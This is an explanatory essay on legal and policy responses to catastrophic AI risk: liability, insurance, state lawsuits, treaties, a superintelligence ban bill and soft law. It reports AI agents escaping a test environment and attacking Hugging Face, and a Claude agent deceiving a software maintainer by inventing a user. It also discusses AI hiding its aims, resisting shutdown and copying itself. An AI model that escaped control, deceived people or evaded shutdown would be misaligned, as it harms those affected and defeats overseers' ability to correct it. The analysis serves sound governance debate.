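Suppose a lab plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected cost of $10 billion. The model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a warning accident small enough for the lab to compensate. If punitive damages for that accident are $100 billion, the lab's expected payment is $10 billion, so it bears the full expected cost of the larger loss in advance.

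Suppose $2 billion of extra safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 5,000. The lab's expected liability would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, so it would buy the safeguards even if no official knew about them. If no such safeguards existed and the launch would earn only $6 billion, the lab would wait, because its expected liability would still be $10 billion.

American law makes awards like this very hard to get. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the warning accident in the example did $50 million of harm, the punitive award would be 2,000 times that. Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, although the Supreme Court came close in 1993. It upheld $10 million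 in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's bad-faith scheme over oil and gas rights could have cost the victim far more.

Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. Companies would also know in advance what they might owe, which matters because the expectation of liability is what changes their behaviour. But while a legislature can drop the malice requirement, it can't override a constitutional limit.

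### When the bill never arrives

The calculation works only if the lab can pay and a warning accident is reasonably likely. The table shows the same hypothetical lab, now with assets of $200 billion, as warning accidents become rarer. The figures exclude ordinary compensation.

| Chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed | Most the lab can pay | Expected cost the lab bears |
|---|---|---|---|
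| 1 in 2 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $200 billion | $200 million |

When the chance of a warning is 1 in 1,000, the lab bears a fiftieth of the cost it imposes. The formula fails for extinction even when warnings are fairly common. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, the earlier figure for the lives of everyone now alive, then a 1 in 1,000 risk with a 1 in 10 chance of a warning requires damages of $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

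Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warnings are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. The obvious exception would be a system that hides its aims until it can succeed. Labs might also work hard to prevent the small accidents that cost them money without making a catastrophe any less likely. In his replies to readers, Weil says damages should depend heavily on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A court would then have to estimate that effect as well as the risk itself.

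Proving causation is a separate obstacle. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the system caused their injury. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over a mass shooting that she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. An engineered pandemic would be even harder to trace if the attacker had used three companies' models and several textbooks.

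Weil's scheme also needs enough time for a trial between the warning and the catastrophe, because nobody could sue after an extinction. A lab that expects to build superintelligence within months of its first serious accident may reasonably believe it will never pay damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The insurer would risk losing money and would gain none of the prestige of being first, so it should be more cautious than a chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A developer could not deploy its model if it could neither find affordable cover nor persuade investors to put up the money instead. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for a talk he gave that February, lists insurance, strict liability and punitive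 damages as the three parts of his plan.

Such a rule could come close to a ban. Anthropic has warned its investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and if no insurer will write the policy, only a very rich developer could release the model. Weil would probably accept that result for a model nobody can show to be safe. He rejects, for AI, the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear plant operators insure against accidents up to a limit and the public carries the risk above it. He says this may be tolerable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe.

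Insurers have so far been divided over whether to cover ordinary AI harms. In 2025, some at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses that result when a company's AI tool performs badly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Policies for faulty chatbots cover far smaller losses than a pandemic would cause, and the exclusions suggest that many insurers don't yet trust themselves to price even these smaller risks.

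### What liability cannot buy

Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) lists public goods first among the things his proposal cannot provide. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Much safety research is a public good. If a lab spends $1 billion on a method for detecting deceptive models and publishes it, every rival can use it. Liability rewards the lab for making its own models safer but not for preventing catastrophes from its rivals' models, so the lab will spend too little on such research or keep the results secret. Weil proposes that governments and philanthropists fund this research through grants and prizes.

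Some harms are too spread out or too indirect for a lawsuit. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to the accident, but no court would hold it liable, so he thinks some direct regulation of openly published models may be needed.

Strict rules in one country could also push development into another. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment unless a treaty obliged courts in its own country to enforce it. Governments are usually immune from suits for damages, and the threat of damages has little effect on officials who answer to voters rather than shareholders. If the US government nationalised the leading labs, Weil's plan would lose most of its effect just as the systems became most powerful.

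### Suing over a danger that has not hurt anyone

Reckless endangerment would be hard to prove against an AI developer, even one whose own chief executive gives a 10% chance of human extinction. A person who fires a gun towards a crowd commits a crime even if every shot misses, and jurors already know that bullets can kill. In a case against a developer, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that training a model creates a serious risk of death, while expert witnesses disagreed about whether the risk was real.

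Judges are this cautious because people should be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and because opponents of vaccines or nuclear power would also bring forecasts if a forecast were enough to stop a business. Federal courts therefore hear private claims only from someone whose injury has happened or is imminent. Florida's Attorney General did open a criminal investigation of OpenAI in 2026, but that was after prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with the man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

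Scott Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (September 2025) offers a more radical explanation. Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that law authorises harm and protects those who cause it, and that people are wrong to see it mainly as a restraint on power. Until the early 1990s, English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence, even though England was generally considered to be governed by the rule of law. After the financial crash of 2008, taxpayers paid while most of those responsible escaped punishment. Veitch expects AI companies to enjoy the same organised impunity, because the ordinary law of property and corporations lets them build first and leaves others with the damage.

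He also argues that as AI systems begin to act independently of their makers, the distinction between legal and illegal will no longer apply to them. In his view, they can't be shamed, jailed or frightened, so applying a statute to them would be pointless.

Veitch's account of impunity is the more persuasive half of his argument. Limited liability does protect shareholders when a disaster costs more than their company is worth, and Weil wants to close that gap. But the law doesn't need to punish an AI system, just as it doesn't need to punish a horse, because it can make the owner pay. Veitch replies to would-be reformers that holding AI power to account would mean giving up property and the other foundations of a market economy, but strict liability for dynamite did not require that. His argument is stronger for a system that has escaped its owner entirely, since making the owner pay won't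 bring it back under control.

### The suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have found ways around some of these obstacles. They can enforce consumer protection laws without an injured client, and they can sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean water.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on ten counts including negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). In September, the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bot Mutiny (2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier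 AI*). OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company also had other reasons to pause after a summer of accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of their allegations concern teenagers, suicide and bad medical advice, but Idaho also accused the company of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Some states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI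 can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Texas has also sued on consumer protection grounds.

The model for these cases is New Mexico's suit against Meta, which ended in $942 million of penalties and other relief because Meta had called its platforms safe for children when, the state argued, it knew otherwise. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) concludes that the new cases may likewise depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. The states could obtain internal test records that no outsider has seen, and a win would show that the company misled people about its safety work, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that openly warned its customers of extinction would be much harder to hold liable for deception, even if its models were more dangerous.

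On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings about the end of the world from the companies' own executives. California lets private parties use this law only if they have lost money or property, and Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. They therefore have to establish their own loss before the court can consider the danger to humanity.

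California's own suit, filed days later, comes closest to addressing loss of control. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is suing for public nuisance as well as unfair competition, so his case, unlike one based only on deception, depends partly on how dangerous the testing was.

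The Hugging Face attack comes very close to what Weil calls a warning accident, because it did limited damage but revealed a failure that could have been much worse. California's penalties, however, are for violations of the law and include no surcharge for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Under Weil's rule, Hugging Face could ask for such a surcharge, but the court would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe, as a verifier would under the FRONTIER Act. Weil argues in defence that regulators have to make the same guess before anything has failed, whereas a jury could at least examine how the agents got out and what they did next.

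## Banning or slowing advanced AI through law and treaty

Licensing and liability schemes let a developer continue building advanced AI if it passes its tests or can pay for its accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no developer should be allowed to continue. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI would kill every human being.

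### The case for a ban

Engineers write the program that trains an AI model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model is trying to achieve, so a developer can reward good behaviour without knowing which goals produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence trained this way to end up with strange goals that nobody chose. It would have reasons to get rid of people even if it didn't hate them, because almost any ambitious goal takes energy and materials that people also use, and because people might try to switch it off.

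Yudkowsky and Soares think tests can't show whether control methods will work on a stronger system, because engineers can try them only on systems too weak to escape. By the time engineers found out, the stronger system could already defeat humanity. Aircraft makers are better placed, since a test flight closely resembles a commercial flight and they can fix the design after a crash. The two want a worldwide ban because they think a single careless company's system would kill everyone.

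The weakest step in the argument is the claim that control methods developed on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones. If capabilities rise gradually, people may notice and survive each generation's failures, and engineers could learn from them. The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this, because it did little damage but OpenAI heard about it from the victim.

Still, people can support a ban without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Amodei's lower figure for the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%, and no aviation regulator would certify an airliner with a 10% chance of crashing.

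### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence while leaving today's AI applications available. It would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations. Developers would have to declare their plans for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations and accept monitoring.

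Those limits are low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 calculations, twenty times the ceiling. GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10^21, so a developer could still train a model that size without telling anyone.

The draft relies on controlling hardware because the parties wouldn't trust one another. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and could demand access to suspicious sites. (Whether they would catch a determined cheat is a separate problem.)

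The most intrusive rules concern research. A cap on computing power becomes less effective as researchers learn to build capable AI with less of it, so the draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would be banning certain computer science experiments, which democracies have rarely done outside nuclear weapons research. This is a severe restriction, but without it the cap might work for only a few years.

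Each country would have to make violations illegal at home. If a government defied the agreement, the others could take protective action against its AI programme. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This follows from his premise that one builder could kill everyone, since sanctions can take years to work. But a government that bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centre on faulty intelligence could also cause a catastrophe. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

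### The Sanders-Casar bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence in two ways: a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

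An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI was already selling the banned product. The later wording makes that argument harder, though regulators would still struggle to measure when a system had met the definition.

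A ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late to enforce. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions.

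Some current models already have at least one of these characteristics. The Claude agent deceived a software maintainer by inventing a second user, so a literal reading of the ban could outlaw models that people use every day. Sanders and Casar's summary suggests a gentler approach to some dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a shutdown command, with a new federal agency supervising their removal.

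That agency would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

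The length of the pause would depend on appointments and rule-making. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted rapid development could fill them and issue weak rules within months. Either could happen whether or not anyone had learned to control the technology.

Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced dissolution. A company might treat a fine as an expense of launching early, but it couldn't treat its own dissolution that way.

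*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

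Casar also acknowledged the objection that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one, but the American pause would start immediately, and Chinese developers are only months behind. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies benefit from more capable American models. That should help for a while, though less as China's own research improves.

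### Slowing down without stopping

On 12 September, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of theirs, had already asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

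In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps build the next generation. The second is that the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

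His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as illegal.
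- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and OpenAI has also committed to them. The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are slowing down too.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want companies to halt training or technical progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed with an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In it, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits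 are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that.

OpenAI takes a similar position. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Sam Altman distinguishes pacing from stopping. He expects progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be because monitoring and careful safety arguments take time and money. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, went a little further and backed international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

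All these executives profit from continued development, so their opposition to a ban is weaker evidence than their willingness to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep building stronger systems as long as evaluators were satisfied with the precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares would also object that if those precautions don't work on a superintelligence, slowing down only delays the disaster by a few years.

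### An inspectorate, a chip treaty and a joint project

Any worldwide limit on advanced AI needs inspectors and a reason for countries to let them in. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a separate institution for each, and a third to train the AI.

A proposed International AI Agency would carry out inspections. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully and checks that they don't divert material into weapons. The AI agency would share research and benefits among its members and monitor how each regulates its own developers. It would start with safety tests, building on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

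To give countries a reason to cooperate, Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return can share in peaceful nuclear technology. Under the chip agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulations. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it.

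This kind of control may be easier for chips than for nuclear equipment. Belfield found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items covered by the main nuclear export controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

His joint project would bring together the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models in a few highly secure facilities. It would start with a pilot, absorb its members' remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Companies inside it would no longer race one another, and thieves would have fewer places to steal models from.

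An inspectorate and a chip agreement could enforce either MIRI's ban or Amodei's slower pace, because inspectors can check a low limit much as they would a high one. The joint project is harder to reconcile with a ban. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as dangerous in an allied government's facility as in a company's, and China might respond to the project by speeding up its own programme.

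Writing in 2024, Belfield assumed that better models would continue to need far more computing power. He accepted that all his proposals would lose much of their justification if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

### When the limits should end

Governments are unlikely to give up the benefits of AI without knowing when they might regain them, and a government that sees no lawful way out of a treaty has more reason to cheat. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used in training, then raise the cap as conditions are met. He surveyed earlier agreements, from nuclear arms treaties to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had served its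 purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Omitting an exit clause from an AI treaty would not guarantee that every country stays in it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally prevents a country from quitting a treaty that has no exit clause, but it makes an exception for some fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks a signatory might invoke this exception if a non-signatory was about to overtake it in AI.

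The table shows the main ways to decide when to relax the limits, with the problems he identifies.

| Condition | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute when it has arrived | Companies prepare to race as soon as it passes, however great the danger |
| No serious AI incidents | Damage is fairly easy to measure | Saboteurs could stage incidents, and safety under the limits may not last without them |
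| Expert approval of safety methods | Comes closest to judging the danger itself | Governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts |
| A global AI project | Reduces competition between developers | A country whose participation is required could block the ending |

Finke would postpone the choice by giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so signatories could respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips.

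Five years is long enough to learn something and short enough for a cautious government to accept. But if the signatories agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, the limits would lapse even if no one had shown that AI was safe. MIRI's conditions, as Finke reports them, are stricter. They include an established consensus that alignment methods work and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. The limits would stay in force while experts disagreed, which is safer but could make the treaty permanent in practice. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has no end condition, although a later Congress could repeal it.

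### Does existing law already require action?

A new treaty could take years to negotiate, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Human rights law requires governments to take active steps to protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Experts generally accept that the risk of extinction from AI isn't zero. If precaution is a general principle of international law, as Druzin and colleagues maintain, governments must regulate now.

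The claim about the right to life is fairly well supported. In 2018, the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that a government's duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats from private companies. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland for doing too little about climate change, although it relied on the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

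The claim about precaution is more doubtful. Governments have written the precautionary principle into many environmental treaties, but in 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only a trend towards making it binding on every country. Climate scientists can also point to harm they have already measured, which nobody can do for human extinction from AI.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, a government could claim to have done its duty by passing a disclosure law like California's. Enforcement would be weakest in the United States and China, where it would matter most. The United States doesn't let individuals file complaints against it with the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but never ratified the treaty that the committee oversees. Diplomats could still use the argument to press for negotiations.

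The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply it to their own agencies and have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. It allows an exemption for national security, leaves out defence and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, although a loss of control could begin in one of those systems. The convention requires governments to consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban, but it doesn't ban any.

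Membership is also a problem for the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Schwab and colleagues count eleven countries from outside the Council that helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the others were wealthy. None came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or mainland East Asia, so China had no part in writing it.

### What to do with the extra time

The main objection to a pause is that it only postpones the danger. Chip makers would keep improving their chips unless the pause covered them too, and researchers would find more efficient ways to train models. When the pause ended, companies might build much stronger systems in a single jump, which could be more dangerous than steady progress because they would have fewer small failures to learn from.

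Amodei held a version of this objection in 2023, when some researchers first called for a pause. He didn't see how anyone would use the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. For example, researchers could recreate the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack, change one part of the training at a time, and see which change prevents the attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

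His reply supports a temporary halt almost as well as a slowdown, because researchers could do much of this work on existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares have less confidence in this work, since they doubt that lessons from today's models will apply to a superintelligence. They think a halt might have to last decades, and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that more capable people could attempt the problem.

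If AI could cure major diseases, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, but carries a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so eliminating it would justify a pause of up to 40 years, even without counting future generations. If research during the pause only lowered the risk to 9%, that would justify a pause of at most four years.

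## Soft law, ethics codes and moral norms

Companies will keep releasing stronger models while governments debate bans and treaties. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, expects soft law to fill much of the gap. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls it second-best because governments cannot directly enforce it, but says it is often "the only game in town" at first.

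### The case for soft law

Marchant argues for soft law partly because it is faster. A legislature has to pass a bill, and an agency then has to write rules under it. A standards body or a group of companies can adopt a guideline as soon as its members agree, and change it if it turns out to be wrong. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months.

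Soft law also crosses borders, because a company in Tokyo can follow the same standard as one in Toronto without either government giving up any power. It can cover subjects that no agency has authority over, and in 2019 Marchant included existential risk from superintelligence among these. Its drafters often know more than regulators do, and Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* describes them as experts much closer to the technology. For frontier models, relying on their expertise is also a danger, because many of them work for the companies that would have to follow the rules.

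Marchant acknowledges that only responsible companies comply with soft law, that its wording is often too vague to check, and that some companies use a code to look as if they are dealing with a problem. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes from around the world. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he reports that about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for making sure their promises were kept.

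He also points out that guidelines work best when every company gains by following them. A manufacturer that ignored the Wi-Fi standard would sell routers that laptops couldn't connect to. But a company that follows a safety guideline for frontier models loses time and falls behind competitors that ignore it. Partial compliance reduces ordinary harms in proportion to the number of companies that comply, but it helps much less with extinction if one careless developer is enough to cause it.

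### Standards, codes, frameworks and tests

Soft law for frontier AI comes in four main forms:

- Technical standards are detailed specifications, mostly from international bodies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), for example, has one on fail-safe design, which covers mechanisms that limit the harm when an autonomous system goes wrong. It planned to finish the standard by the end of 2021 and published it in 2024, so soft law isn't always quick.
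- Codes of practice explain how to meet a broader duty. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, then checks each model against that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.
- Company safety frameworks are documents that developers write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices serious help with biological weapons.
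- In voluntary government testing, a developer lets officials examine a model that no law requires it to show them. In 2024 Anthropic gave the American and British AI safety institutes early access to a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither institute could have blocked the release.

Standards also have a representation problem. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, note that some standards bodies charge participation fees, which can shut out charities and poorer countries. They count 33 member countries on the main international committee for AI standards, and many of the large ones also help write nanotechnology standards.

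### How soft law hardens

Marchant says soft law can "harden" into law that a court or agency will enforce. His early example for AI is a 2018 resolution by California's legislature supporting the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that researchers had agreed on at a conference the year before. The example is weak because the resolution didn't require anyone to do anything.

Safety frameworks started as voluntary commitments. Within a year of Anthropic's first framework, sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. In 2025 California made frameworks compulsory for large developers through SB 53. Legislators could require them with some confidence because companies had already shown that they were practical. The law lets each company choose its own danger thresholds.

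Courts can harden soft law without waiting for a legislature. In the earlier example of a gas leak at an AI-run chemical plant, the victims had to name a reasonable precaution that the developer had neglected. A published standard could give them one. If the IEEE standard recommended a fail-safe and the developer had left it out, they could offer this as evidence of negligence, even though the standard was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could also treat a broken public promise to follow a code as a deceptive business practice. (A cautious lawyer might respond by advising the company to promise less.)

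Businesses can also use contracts to require developers to follow a code. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system unless an outside body certifies that the developer follows a particular code. An insurer can make the same demand before it provides cover, as some insurers did with nanotechnology companies. The leading scientific journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed the field's agreed standards, which Marchant considers a powerful incentive.

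These methods work only if someone can withhold something the developer wants. A stem cell researcher needs publications, but a frontier AI lab can do without them. If a lab uses its most dangerous model only internally, there are no customers who could refuse to buy it.

### Why medical ethics works better than AI ethics

Many soft-law documents on AI are lists of ethical principles. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted one in 2021. It says that AI should be safe, fair and explainable, that it should respect privacy and human rights, and that people should remain responsible for what it does. It also says that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

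The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a similar list in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies borrowed heavily from it a month later. Since a revision in 2024, the OECD's list has also included the principle that there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that might cause undue harm. People would want this if they lost control of an AI system, but the principle doesn't specify how to shut down a system that has copied itself to other machines.

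By 2019, at least 84 groups had published lists of AI principles, many of which resembled the ones doctors use. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, thinks people expect too much from these lists. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argues that principles work in medicine because the profession gives them four kinds of support that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, their patients' health, and a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. An AI developer has no one in the patient's position, since its managers answer to shareholders and the people its models affect may never have dealt with the company.

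Medicine also has a long tradition, which includes learning from its own crimes and mistakes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable history, and if the feared harm is extinction, they can't learn from it after it happens.

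Hospitals use tested methods for applying principles to real cases, such as ethics committees and detailed precedents. A developer who wants to build a "fair" system has to decide what fairness means, and two developers can sincerely reach incompatible answers. A doctor who breaks the rules can be sued for malpractice or lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from one of the main computing associations can keep working.

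Mittelstadt wrote mainly about problems such as privacy and discrimination, and some parts of his argument apply to extinction better than others. People can agree that killing everyone is wrong without agreeing on what fairness means, and the developers would die too. Developers' disagreements are mostly about how likely extinction is and who should decide whether to risk it. Mittelstadt's point about methods is stronger for extinction than for his own examples, because engineers have no reliable test for whether a very capable model would try to take over. Since 2019, governments have made AI companies more accountable, but not individual engineers.

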